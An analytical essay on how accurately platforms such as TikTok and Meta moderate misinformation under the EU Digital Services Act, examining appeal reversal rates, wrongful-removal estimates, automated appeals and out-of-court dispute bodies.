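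In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached the duty to share public data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission found that the companies' procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach. TikTok said it was reviewing the findings and argued that loosening its data safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law. A final decision against either company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

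By KPMG's count, the Commission had concluded three DSA investigations by January 2026, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But the auditors had issued no negative opinions on data access, though KPMG notes that they did limited testing and that investigations were still open.

Public data can't show whether removals were correct. To check that, researchers need access to non-public data, and detailed rules for this access took effect on 29 October 2025. In principle, a vetted team could request a random sample of removed videos along with the system's scores and the moderators' decisions. But Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that the organisation's requests from January 2026 had received no response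 by publication.

Users can supply some of the missing data. TikTok for Science asks people to donate their watch histories through a University of Zurich website, because public data show what people posted but not what each person saw. TikTok doesn't have to choose or approve the sample. But the donors are volunteers, and people who watch a lot of false videos may be less willing to share their histories with scientists.

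### Differences between languages

Researchers have good reason to expect error rates to differ between languages. Detection models trained in one language often perform poorly in others, according to research that Amarasinghe and colleagues review. But the available figures don't separate differences in moderation from differences in what people post.

In the October SIMODS sample, prevalence on TikTok was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain. TikTok may miss more false videos in French, or French users may post and watch more of them. Each country also had its own team of fact-checkers, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how the teams judged videos.

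TikTok's removal speed also varies by country. In the second half of 2025, it made 90% of its misinformation removals in the EU within 24 hours, but only 67% of those in Lithuania. TikTok reported 94% in Estonia and 95% in Latvia, so a shortage of moderators for small languages seems an unlikely explanation. Lithuania had only 1,086 misinformation removals, so one late batch could explain its lower figure. These percentages exclude violations that TikTok never removed.

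Appeal success rates vary by country too, but they depend on who appeals. A proper comparison would need a random sample of removed videos in each language. At 865 videos per language, covering the EU's 24 official languages would take about 21,000 checks. Even then, chance could explain a gap of nearly three percentage points between two languages, because both estimates would have a margin of error.

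### Unequal sanctions under one rule

Political groups often cite unequal sanctions as evidence of bias. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, tested that inference on 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended more than four times as often as those who had shared a pro-Biden one.

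But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This remained true when politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which together included people from 16 countries. They concluded that a neutral rule against misinformation would probably lead to more sanctions against conservatives.

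One objection is that this doesn't show Twitter was neutral. The researchers couldn't see why it had suspended each account, and some suspensions may have had nothing to do with misinformation. A biased platform could also produce a gap of the same size. Another objection is that a link to an unreliable site may lead to an accurate article, so a site's quality is only a rough measure of whether a user broke a rule.

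A deeper objection is that the choice of rules can itself be biased. A platform that strictly enforces rules on election fraud claims but ignores exaggerated claims about a new tax, for example, will sanction one side more, even if it applies each rule fairly. Panels of Republicans can help answer the charge that liberal experts decided which sites were bad, but they can't show that the platform chose the right subjects to police.

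Comparing sanctions between groups therefore gives only weak evidence about bias, whether the sanctions are equal or unequal. Suppose two groups each post 10,000 videos, and 1,000 of group A's videos break the rule but only 200 of group B's do. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the videos that break the rule and wrongly removes 1% of the videos that follow it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
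| Violations | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct removals | 800 | 160 |
| Wrongful removals | 90 | 98 |
| Share of all videos removed | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Precision | 90% | 62% |

The system has the same recall and the same false alarm rate for both groups, but each group can still make an accurate complaint. Group A loses more than three times as many videos as group B, while 38% of group B's removals are wrong, compared with 10% of group A's.

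The platform could equalise the number of removals only by treating the groups differently. It would have to take down at least 690 videos that broke no rules to reach 890 removals in group B, or leave at least 742 violations online to limit group A's removals to 258. It could raise group B's precision towards group A's with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more of group B's violations.

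This conflict arises whenever groups break a rule at different rates and the system makes mistakes. A more accurate system reduces the conflict, but even a perfect one would remove five times as many of group A's videos.

To test for bias, a researcher would compare recall and false alarm rates between the groups, using labellers who can't see who posted each video. Testing for political bias is harder because most users never tell a platform how they vote. The researcher would have to infer their politics from what they post or whom they follow, and mistakes in that step could hide a real difference between the groups.

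## Appeals inside the platform

If TikTok wrongly removes the doctor's video about Covid vaccines, the doctor's first remedy is to appeal to TikTok. An appeal can correct that mistake, which comparing error rates between groups can't do. Appeal totals also give outsiders a rough idea of how many other removals were wrong.

### From the notice to the decision

To contest a decision, a creator has to know what the platform did and why. Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the platform to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons by the day the restriction begins. The platform must name the restriction, the facts it relied on and the rule it applied, and explain why the video broke that rule. It doesn't have to send a statement to users whose contact details it lacks or who post deceptive commercial spam in bulk.

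Creators can appeal more effectively when the notice identifies what was flagged. For example, a doctor might open a video with a false claim and spend the rest of it refuting that claim. If the notice identifies the opening sentence, the doctor can point to the refutation, but if it gives only "misinformation" as the reason, the doctor has to guess what went wrong.

TikTok's in-app notice names the violation and has a "disagree" option that opens the appeal. Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, from the day they learn of the decision. TikTok allows 180 days, one to four days short of six calendar months.

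The DSA sets no deadline for the platform's answer. Article 20, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". The platform must give reasons for its decision on the complaint, and it must reverse its original decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds.

Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, and a platform may not fully automate them. This rule applies only to appeals, so software can remove the doctor's video without human involvement but can't reject the appeal by itself. The rule makes sense because the same software is likely to repeat its mistake. If the speech recogniser dropped the word "not" from the doctor's correction, it will probably drop it again, whereas a person listening to the video would hear it.

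The "supervision" required by law could still be minimal. A reviewer who approves 500 software recommendations an hour spends about seven seconds on each, which is not enough time to watch a forty-second video once. TikTok promises more than the law requires. It says trained moderators review every appeal against a removed video, a removed comment or an account ban.

That promise is at least feasible. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles large platforms' reports for July to December 2025, in which TikTok recorded 15.4 million complaints. Roughly 3,700 people moderated its EU content at the time, so each would average about 34 complaints per working day. Moderators could handle that many and still have time for other work, although a disputed factual claim can take far longer to check than a rude comment.

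If the appeal succeeds, the video goes back online. The DSA doesn't require the platform to make up for the viewers the creator lost in the meantime.

### Whether creators learn of limits on reach and labels

A creator can see when a platform removes a video, but may not be able to tell when it stops recommending one. If the doctor's videos usually get 5,000 views and this one gets 300, the platform may have limited its reach, or people may have found it dull. Leerssen, in *An end to shadow banning?*, uses "shadow banning" for sanctions that the affected person can't detect, and contrasts demotion and delisting with removals and suspensions, which people can observe.

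Article 17 lists demotion among the restrictions that require a statement of reasons. It applies to restrictions on specific items, so TikTok has to explain why it made a particular video ineligible for the For You feed. TikTok doesn't have to notify every creator who loses viewers because a general change to the recommendation system happens to favour other subjects.

TikTok's own account of its notices is less clear. Its report under the EU Code lists four triggers for a notice:

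- removing a video or otherwise restricting access to it
- banning an account
- restricting a feature such as live streaming
- restricting a creator's ability to earn money

A limit on reach may fall under the first item on the list, but the list doesn't mention the For You feed. In an April 2026 statement, TikTok (2026) gave ineligibility for recommendation as an example of a restriction and said that it notifies users when it acts against their content. Neither document reports how many creators received such a notice.

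It is less clear whether Article 17 applies to videos that TikTok holds back from the feed while a fact-checker examines them. The article covers restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaks its terms. A platform could argue that it imposes a temporary hold for neither reason, although a two-day hold can harm a news video as much as a permanent limit.

Creators have weaker protection against labels. A label that leaves a video's visibility unchanged probably isn't a restriction under Article 17, and the right to complain under Article 20 covers much the same list of decisions. If a platform wrongly attaches such a label to a true video, the creator may therefore have no right under the DSA to an explanation or an appeal. TikTok's "unverified" label is different because it also limits the video's reach, and TikTok says it notifies the creator.

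Under its misinformation policy, TikTok limits the reach of videos more often than it removes them. But its appeals table covers only removed videos, and it publishes no results for appeals against limits on reach, so outsiders can't see whether anyone has made such an appeal or won one.

### TikTok's appeal results

TikTok creators in the EU won most of their appeals against removals in the second half of 2025. The first three columns below come from TikTok's report, and the last is the number of reversals divided by the number of removals under the same policy.

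| Policy | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 62,111 | 45,307 | 72.9% | 20.8% |
| Elections and civic processes | 5,888 | 4,637 | 78.8% | 17.4% |
| Edited and AI-generated media | 37,409 | 32,783 | 87.6% | 19.2% |

The overturn rate is highest for edited and AI-generated media, but a slightly larger share of removals were reversed under the misinformation policy. Creators appealed about 28% of misinformation removals and 22% of removals under each of the other two policies.

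The overturn rates cover only removals that creators chose to contest, so they don't measure the error rate across all removals. Someone who knowingly posted a hoax has less reason to appeal than a doctor whose correction was removed. If 73% of all misinformation removals were wrong, creators would have left about 114,000 wrongful removals uncontested. That is possible, but the appeals provide no evidence for it.

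The same caution applies to Maynard's description of the reversal rate as "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". An error rate measured on a good random sample would be much closer, since it wouldn't depend on who complains.

TikTok reversed 46.2% of complaints across all its rules, compared with 72.9% for misinformation removals. YouTube reversed 9.6% of 7.0 million complaints. These gaps could reflect differences in moderation, in what each company counts as a complaint, or in who complains.

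The DSA allows platforms to suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in the half-year, or one for every five complaints, which is surprisingly high for a measure aimed at repeat abuse. YouTube may leave complaints from suspended users out of its total, which would inflate the ratio. But if creators fear suspension, some with good cases may not complain.

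### Romania and France

TikTok reversed 56.5% of appealed misinformation removals in Romania and 83.6% in France. The number of removals in each country makes it harder to conclude from these rates that TikTok made more mistakes in France or treated Romanian appeals less fairly.

| Misinformation policy | Removals | Appeals as a share of removals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of removals |
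|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 28,743 | 30.1% | 56.5% | 17.0% |
| France | 37,466 | 20.1% | 83.6% | 16.8% |
| Czech Republic | 2,855 | 39.2% | 83.6% | 32.8% |

TikTok reversed about one removal in six in both Romania and France, although Romanian creators appealed more often. If Romanian creators had appealed only 20.1% of removals and won the same share of appeals as French creators, they would have gained about 4,840 reversals, close to the 4,885 they actually gained. On that assumption, nearly all of their other 2,900 or so appeals would have failed.

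The Czech Republic and France have the same overturn rate, but reversals equalled almost a third of removals in the Czech Republic, nearly twice the French share. A ranking by overturn rate would put Romania well below both countries and would not show this difference between them.

Romania's low overturn rate in disputes about facts and elections may reflect weak appeals, but TikTok's reviewers may also have wrongly rejected more appeals there. Under the rules on edited and AI-generated media, Romanian creators again appealed much more often than French creators (24% of removals against 12%), yet they won almost equally often (87.3% and 87.8%). Frequent appeals therefore aren't always weak, and the low overturn rate seems to be specific to disputes about facts and elections. Finding the cause would require rechecking a random sample of rejected Romanian appeals.

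### A minimum for wrongful removals

Reversals are more informative when compared with removals. TikTok reversed 45,307 misinformation removals, accepting that it had made about that many mistakes. The reversals equal 20.8% of the 218,163 videos it removed under the policy in the same six months. If both figures describe the same videos, at least a fifth of the removals were wrong, so precision was at most about 79%.

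The true share of wrongful removals depends on the 156,052 removals that nobody contested:

share of removals that were wrong = 20.8% + 71.5% × (share of uncontested removals that were wrong)

If every uncontested removal was correct, the share of removals that were wrong stays at 20.8%. If one in ten uncontested removals was wrong, the share rises to 28%, and if three in ten were wrong, it rises to 42%. Some uncontested removals must have been mistakes, because not every creator with a good case will appeal. TikTok also rejected 16,804 appeals, and any it rejected wrongly would raise the share further.

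The 20.8% minimum could be too high for several reasons. One is that creators have 180 days to appeal, so some of the reversals may concern videos that TikTok removed before July. This hardly matters if removals are steady, since late appeals from one period replace those that spill over into the next, but it does matter when removals fall sharply. For example, a platform might remove 400,000 videos in one half-year and 200,000 in the next, and eventually reverse 15% of each group. If a fifth of those reversals came a half-year late, the platform would record 36,000 reversals in the second half-year, or 18% of that period's removals instead of 15%.

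TikTok may also restore a video for reasons other than a mistake. It might have relaxed a rule since the removal, or new evidence might have shown that a seemingly false claim was true. In the second case, whether the removal was an error depends on whether the rule covers false claims or claims that looked false at the time. A reviewer might also decide that a video should stay online but out of the For You feed. The removal still counts as wrongful, although TikTok was right to intervene.

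Reviewers can also restore videos that did break the rule. They may watch the doctor's correction and miss a second, false claim near the end, or give the creator the benefit of the doubt under time pressure. TikTok says it audits appeals and investigates the causes of errors, but its report doesn't include the audit results.

For the share of wrongful removals to be below 10%, about 52% of the reversals would have to be mistaken or belong to other periods, even if every removal that was unchallenged or upheld on appeal was correct. The 20.8% is therefore better treated as a rough minimum than as a proven one.

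In its April 2026 statement, TikTok cited a different figure as data on the accuracy of its moderation. It had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is also a rough minimum for errors, not a measure of accuracy, and it combines removals for misinformation with removals under every other rule.

### Why appeals reveal so little about missed violations

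A creator whose false video stays online has nothing to appeal, so creators' appeals do not reveal missed violations. A platform could remove 100 of 10,000 violations, wrongly remove nothing and lose no appeals, while missing 99% of the violations.

The DSA allows people who report a video to complain if the platform refuses to act, as someone might have done over the faked videos of Professor Taylor-Robinson. Those complaints could reveal some misses, but TikTok's table covers only appeals over removed videos. Even a full count would include only videos that somebody noticed, reported and pursued after a refusal, and viewers who believe a false claim won't do that.

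Appeals can also create misses. If one in ten of TikTok's reversals of misinformation removals was mistaken, about 4,500 videos that broke the rule went back online. A platform that wants to improve its record on wrongful removals could have its reviewers grant appeals more readily, and the resulting harm would not appear in its appeal figures.

### The cost of waiting

TikTok removed 82% of the videos it counted as misinformation before anyone had watched them. When such a removal is wrong, the video reaches no one until an appeal succeeds. If the same share applies to the removals that were reversed, about 37,000 of the 45,307 videos TikTok restored had no views before they were removed.

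The value of restoring a video depends on its subject and the length of the wait. If interest in a news event halves every day, only about 2% of it remains after 130 hours, the median wait for a Facebook appeal in most countries in Meta's report for the same half-year. If the audience for an explanation of vaccine statistics halves every two months, 94% of it remains after the same wait. A platform short of reviewers could therefore reasonably decide appeals over current events first.

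It is hard to establish how long TikTok takes to decide appeals about misinformation. The Code calls for signatories to report the duration of appeals, but TikTok's table gives only the number of appeals, the number of reversals and the success rate. The DSA separately requires platforms to report their median time to decide complaints. A median for all complaints would reveal almost nothing about misinformation appeals, because the 62,111 appeals under TikTok's misinformation policy were about 0.4% of its 15.4 million and could all take a month without noticeably changing the median.

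Data on reach after restoration are even scarcer. In its report, TikTok doesn't say how many views restored videos received, or whether the recommendation system treats them as new uploads. The company could check whether restored videos lose reach by comparing each one with others the same creator posted around the same time. If restored videos did much worse, TikTok could give them the initial exposure a new upload would get, although that wouldn't help a video about an event people no longer care about.

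### Full Fact's video

Full Fact's experience in 2026 shows that an appeal can fail even when the creator is right. TikTok's automated systems had flagged the charity's video on avoiding misinformation. The removal notice repeated a general rule against threats, glorifying violence and promoting crimes, but didn't identify anything in the video that broke it.

Full Fact appealed, and TikTok rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation. The charity could clear the strike against its account only by completing a quiz about the guidelines. Completing the quiz returned the account to good standing but did not restore the video. Although the mistake was TikTok's, the platform also treated Full Fact as a user who needed to learn the rules.

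Full Fact then published an article about the case, asking whether a human moderator had looked at the video and whether the charity could still make videos about any conflict. After publication, TikTok reinstated the video and told Full Fact that there had been a moderation error. Full Fact had added that reply to its article by 7 April.

The reply doesn't make clear whether a person reviewed the appeal. If someone did, the case shows that human review can repeat a machine's mistake; otherwise, TikTok didn't follow the procedure it describes for the EU. But Full Fact is British and the DSA protects users in the EU, so the charity may have had no right under that law to a human decision.

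The case also shows why reversals probably undercount mistakes. If TikTok records the appeal as rejected and the later correction as something else, a removal it admits was wrong won't appear among its successful appeals. It also wouldn't count towards the misinformation figures, because TikTok had applied its rule on violence. A creator who couldn't attract attention with an article might never have got the video back.

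### Automated appeals at Meta

Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would do more of the work of judging which accounts break its rules and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done that work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, drawing on New York Times reporting. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

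One affected user was Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, saying it would permanently delete her information and she could not request another review. Constantin describes the refusal as automated. Because Hanson was in the EU, a refusal made by software alone would have broken Article 20, but the published account doesn't establish whether a person at Meta reviewed her appeal.

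Another was Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Hackers took control of her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the New York Times intervened.

These cases concern banned accounts rather than videos with disputed claims. They are still relevant because repeated strikes for misinformation can also lead to a ban, and a banned creator loses every correct video along with the disputed one.

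Meta denies that AI does the job worse. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts says the new tools make 13% fewer errors than human moderators and detect 10% more violations. If both figures are right, the new tools are better at telling violations from innocent content, because moving a threshold alone would improve one figure and worsen the other. Roberts also says that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about.

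But fewer mistakes per decision doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes in total. If staff made 100,000 mistakes in a million decisions, the new tools would make 87,000. If automation allowed Meta to make 1.2 million decisions, the tools would make about 104,000 mistakes. Roberts's comparison also concerns moderation in general rather than appeals. To defend automated appeals, Meta would need to meet a harder test by showing how often the tools recognise a mistake that an automated system has already made.

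### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and in October 2025 reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively. RTÉ reported that users could appeal, but apparently couldn't explain why they disagreed or send supporting evidence.

This is a serious defect in a dispute about facts. The doctor would want to tell the reviewer that the correction starts after ten seconds, and attach the health statistics behind it. Without this information, a reviewer sees only what the first system or moderator saw, and may well make the same mistake. Someone whose account had been hacked could not attach proof of identity.

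Meta responded by offering changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Facebook and Instagram will add a text box for explaining complaints and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta also promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, which could reveal more missed violations. It has four months, until the end of March 2027, to make the changes.

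The agreement spared Meta a possible fine of more than €12 billion, according to *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* (Kitson, 2026). A Commission spokesman presented the outcome as a success, because the DSA is meant to change how platforms design their services and behave.

Critics doubt that a better form will be enough. Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the commitments don't determine what Meta does with a complaint once it arrives. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, said it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. She said account holders described their efforts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. She wants Meta to say who will check the evidence users attach and what part automation will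 play. She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but has none currently open on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes. It is still investigating Meta's handling of deceptive advertising and disinformation, and the visibility of political content.

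Meta's future reports could show whether the new form helps. In the second half of 2025, when users apparently could not give reasons, a little under 10% of Facebook appeals over demoted "likely misinformation" succeeded. That rate might fall even if the form works, because an easier appeal may attract weaker cases. Better evidence would be a rise in restored posts as a share of all demotions, from about 0.16%, and fewer mistakes found in a recheck of rejected appeals.

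## Review outside the platform

Article 21 of the DSA lets EU users challenge a moderation decision without going to court. They can take the dispute to an independent body, which reviews the decision and tells both sides whether it was right. The ruling does not bind the platform.

### How a dispute works

National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years. A body must be independent of platforms and users, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Certification is valid throughout the EU, so users can choose any body that covers their platform, subject and language. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, counted eleven certified bodies. All are currently free for users, and the platform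 pays whether it wins or loses.

Outside bodies can hear complaints from creators whose videos were removed and from people who reported videos that the platform left up, so they can correct both false positives and false negatives. Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, has also accepted disputes about demoted content and warning screens, which gives some creators a way to contest limits on their reach.

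Reviewers depend largely on the platform for evidence. They can usually open a link to a video that is still online, but they can't see a removed one unless the platform sends it. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the certified bodies, asks for the original video, uncut and untranslated, with its caption and description. A doctor might, for example, explain only in the description that a video quotes a myth to correct it.

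Both sides must engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court at any stage. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been settled. Paddy Leerssen, who studies the DSA at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that people could think of the rulings as advisory. Lawmakers made them non-binding partly because critics feared binding rulings would privatise the work of the courts.

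### Appeals Centre Europe's figures

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
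| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre issues a default decision in the user's favour when the platform does not supply the content for review. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. Only the lower figure reflects the quality of moderation, because the Centre makes default decisions without judging whether the content broke a rule.

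Roughly 5,000 of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The Centre asks for the last item that led to a suspension, but platforms rarely provide it. Courthouse News reported that, in the Centre's first reporting period, TikTok often said it could not locate posts. YouTube sent nothing in that period and objected that the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

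The next table covers only disputes in which the Centre reviewed the content. The misinformation rows combine all platforms, and the TikTok rows combine all policies.

| Dispute | Disagreed with platform | Agreed with platform | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, left up | 96 | 214 | 31% |
| Misinformation, removed | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| TikTok, left up | 353 | 211 | 63% |
| TikTok, removed | 41 | 42 | 49% |

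The zero is inferred from the report's chart, which shows the 12 removal cases as one undivided group, so all 12 had the same outcome. The Centre must have agreed with the platform in all of them, because the highest overturn rate for removals under any policy was 65%, for restricted goods. The report doesn't break down default decisions by policy, so the number of misinformation disputes that ended in one is unknown.

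The result for removals looks very different from TikTok's own appeals, in which creators won 73% of misinformation cases. Many of the strongest complaints had probably already succeeded in those appeals and so never reached an outside body. Twelve cases are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the true overturn rate were 20%, the platform would still win all 12 about 7% of the time.

The 96 successful complaints about content left up are probable false negatives. In one, the organisation International Media Support reported the TikTok video with a fake voiceover about the war in Ukraine as misinformation. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. Complainants lost most misinformation disputes of this kind, perhaps because many false claims don't break the platform's rule.

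### What the overturn rates can show

TikTok's 63% overturn rate depends heavily on hate speech, where the Centre disagreed with TikTok in 242 of 291 disputes over content left up. In the other 273 disputes, the overturn rate was 41%. TikTok's overall rate could therefore change substantially if people complained about different subjects, even if its moderation stayed the same.

The complainants are not typical users either. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed disputes over content that platforms had left up. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time, and with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, 84% of the time. These groups look for posts that break the rules, so their success rate doesn't show how often platforms wrongly leave up an ordinary reported post.

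A platform also affects its overturn rate by choosing which mistakes to correct before a ruling. The German body User Rights sends the complaint to the platform and invites it to reconsider before the body rules. Suppose two platforms each face 100 disputes and are wrong in 60. The first corrects 40 mistakes at once, so the body rules on the remaining 60 disputes and overturns 20, or 33%. The second corrects none and has 60% of its decisions overturned. The more cooperative platform looks more accurate, although both made the same number of mistakes.

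Out-of-court reviews are also rare. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports 165 million internal appeals and just over 1,800 out-of-court reviews in the same period, or about one review for every 92,000 appeals.

These figures can't provide a platform's precision or recall, but each reviewed case gives an outsider's judgement of a particular decision, and a cluster of similar cases can show where to draw a proper sample. DigiQ's results, for example, are a good reason to test how well platforms detect hate speech in Slovak.

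### Whether platforms follow the rulings

The Centre says platforms don't consistently tell it what they did after a ruling. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' complaints but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In a separate case, TikTok told the Centre that it had followed a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech.

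User Rights has better data. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives two measures from User Rights' 2025 report: the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended, and the share in which complainants got what they wanted.

| Platform | Content treated as recommended | Complainant got the result sought |
|---|---|---|
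| TikTok | nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | – | 53% |
| Meta | about 13% | below 7% |

The first measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change, and mistakes that the platform corrected before a ruling. TikTok's rate of compliance with rulings against it could therefore be well below 90%. Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so both employers benefit if platforms take the system seriously. But the gap between TikTok and Meta is too large to dismiss. Raphael Kneer of User Rights also described TikTok as surprisingly cooperative from the start, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert*.

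An outside test gave less favourable results. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, submitted 50 disputes over content it considered illegal, and the bodies decided only 25. They found the content illegal in 20 cases. It was removed in 13 of those (65%), though HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) cautions that the rulings may not have caused every removal. Outcomes varied widely between bodies. User Rights found the content illegal in every case it closed, while the Maltese body ADROIT decided none of its 11 disputes and the Austrian body RTR decided one of 14.

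### A ruling on a climate video

The User Rights decision of July 2025 concerned a TikTok video in which a supposed geoscientist blamed climate change mainly on the sun and called concern about it "hysteria". The caption said climate change was fake. A complainant based in France reported the video in April. TikTok left it up, and the complainant went to User Rights the same day.

TikTok's misinformation policy prohibited content that undermines well-established scientific consensus, including content that denies climate change or misrepresents its causes. User Rights noted that recognised fact-checkers had already found the video's claims inaccurate. It also found that TikTok had not explained its own fact-checking in enough detail or justified its decision. It concluded that the video broke the policy and that TikTok should remove it.

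TikTok argued that the DSA's dispute system didn't apply because the person who posted the video was outside the EU. User Rights replied that only the complainant's location mattered. A European body can therefore recommend the removal of a video that an American posted for an American audience, if someone in France can see it and reports it.

This worries critics in the United States. A 2025 report by the House Judiciary Committee claimed that the DSA could let European authorities shape moderation worldwide, because large platforms may prefer a single set of rules. Gript overstated the ruling's legal force when it wrote that the video had been "ordered removed". User Rights can't enforce its rulings, and in this case it applied TikTok's own rule.

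That answers only part of the objection. The DSA lists carrying out such rulings as one way a large platform can reduce the risks it creates, so a platform worried about regulators has a reason to comply. The platform could hide the video only from EU users, but a ruling that the video breaks its worldwide rules gives it a reason to remove the video everywhere. Critics who think TikTok's climate rule is too broad also have little to gain from a dispute body that applies the rule as written.

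### The Oversight Board and the courts

Meta's Oversight Board and the courts also review moderation decisions, but both handle far fewer disputes than a platform's appeals staff. The table compares their main features.

| | Article 21 bodies | Oversight Board | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Often months | Often years, though urgent orders can be faster |
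| Cost to the user | Currently free | Free | Legal fees, which the winner may recover |
| Reach | EU users of the platforms each body covers | A few cases it selects, on Meta's services only | Any platform within the court's jurisdiction |
| Binding on the platform | No | Yes, for the content at issue | Yes |
| Effect on later decisions | Only if the platform chooses | Recommendations that Meta can reject | Can require changes to rules or procedures |

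If TikTok wrongly removed the doctor's vaccine video, the Oversight Board could not help, because it has no authority over TikTok. A court could order TikTok to restore the video, but the case might cost more than the video was worth. An Article 21 body is the most practical choice, although two months is too long for a video about breaking news, especially a warning about a burst dam.

A ruling on one video doesn't change the system that made the mistake. If TikTok restores the doctor's video but doesn't change its classifier, the classifier may flag the next doctor who quotes the same myth. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use patterns in the rulings to adjust automated thresholds and retrain moderators. That works only if the rulings explain the mistakes. Default decisions don't, and User Rights made 66% of its decisions on restricted content without the information it needed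 for a full review.

Rulings by the Board and the courts have sometimes had effects beyond the case under review. In 2021 the Board reviewed Meta's mistaken removal of an Instagram post that mentioned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. It recommended clearer notices to users, and Meta made some of its notices more specific, as Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* recounts. Also in 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore posts it had removed in 2018. The court held that Facebook's terms were invalid because they didn't guarantee users notice and a chance to respond. Both cases changed how the company had to treat users, but neither directly corrected a classifier.

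The Board and Appeals Centre Europe are also connected financially, because the trust that administers the Board gave the Centre a startup grant. Since Meta created and funded the Board, the grant could raise doubts about the Centre's independence, though the Centre disagreed with Facebook and Instagram in more than half of the content disputes it reviewed.

### The platforms' objections

The most developed objection concerns fees. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from their work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry initiative, argue that free complaints reward bodies for handling as many disputes as possible. They point to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the DSA. In a game that imitated content moderation, outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. But the rulings were binding, and complainants paid a fee that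 was refunded only if they won. The present system has neither feature, so the experiment is weak evidence that the system improves moderation.

The DSA still allows a small fee, but users can choose a body that doesn't charge one. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when new rules abolished the fee to remove a barrier to access.

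A refundable fee would discourage weak complaints, but it would also discourage some good ones. If the fee is *f* and winning is worth *v* to the user, complaining is worthwhile only when:

chance of winning > *f* ÷ (*f* + *v*)

With a €10 fee that is refunded to those who win, a creator who values a restored video at €40 has reason to complain if the chance of winning is above 20%. A viewer who would pay only €2 to see a false video removed needs a chance above 83%. The fee would therefore deter complaints about missed violations much more than complaints about wrongful removals, even if the missed videos do more harm to the public.

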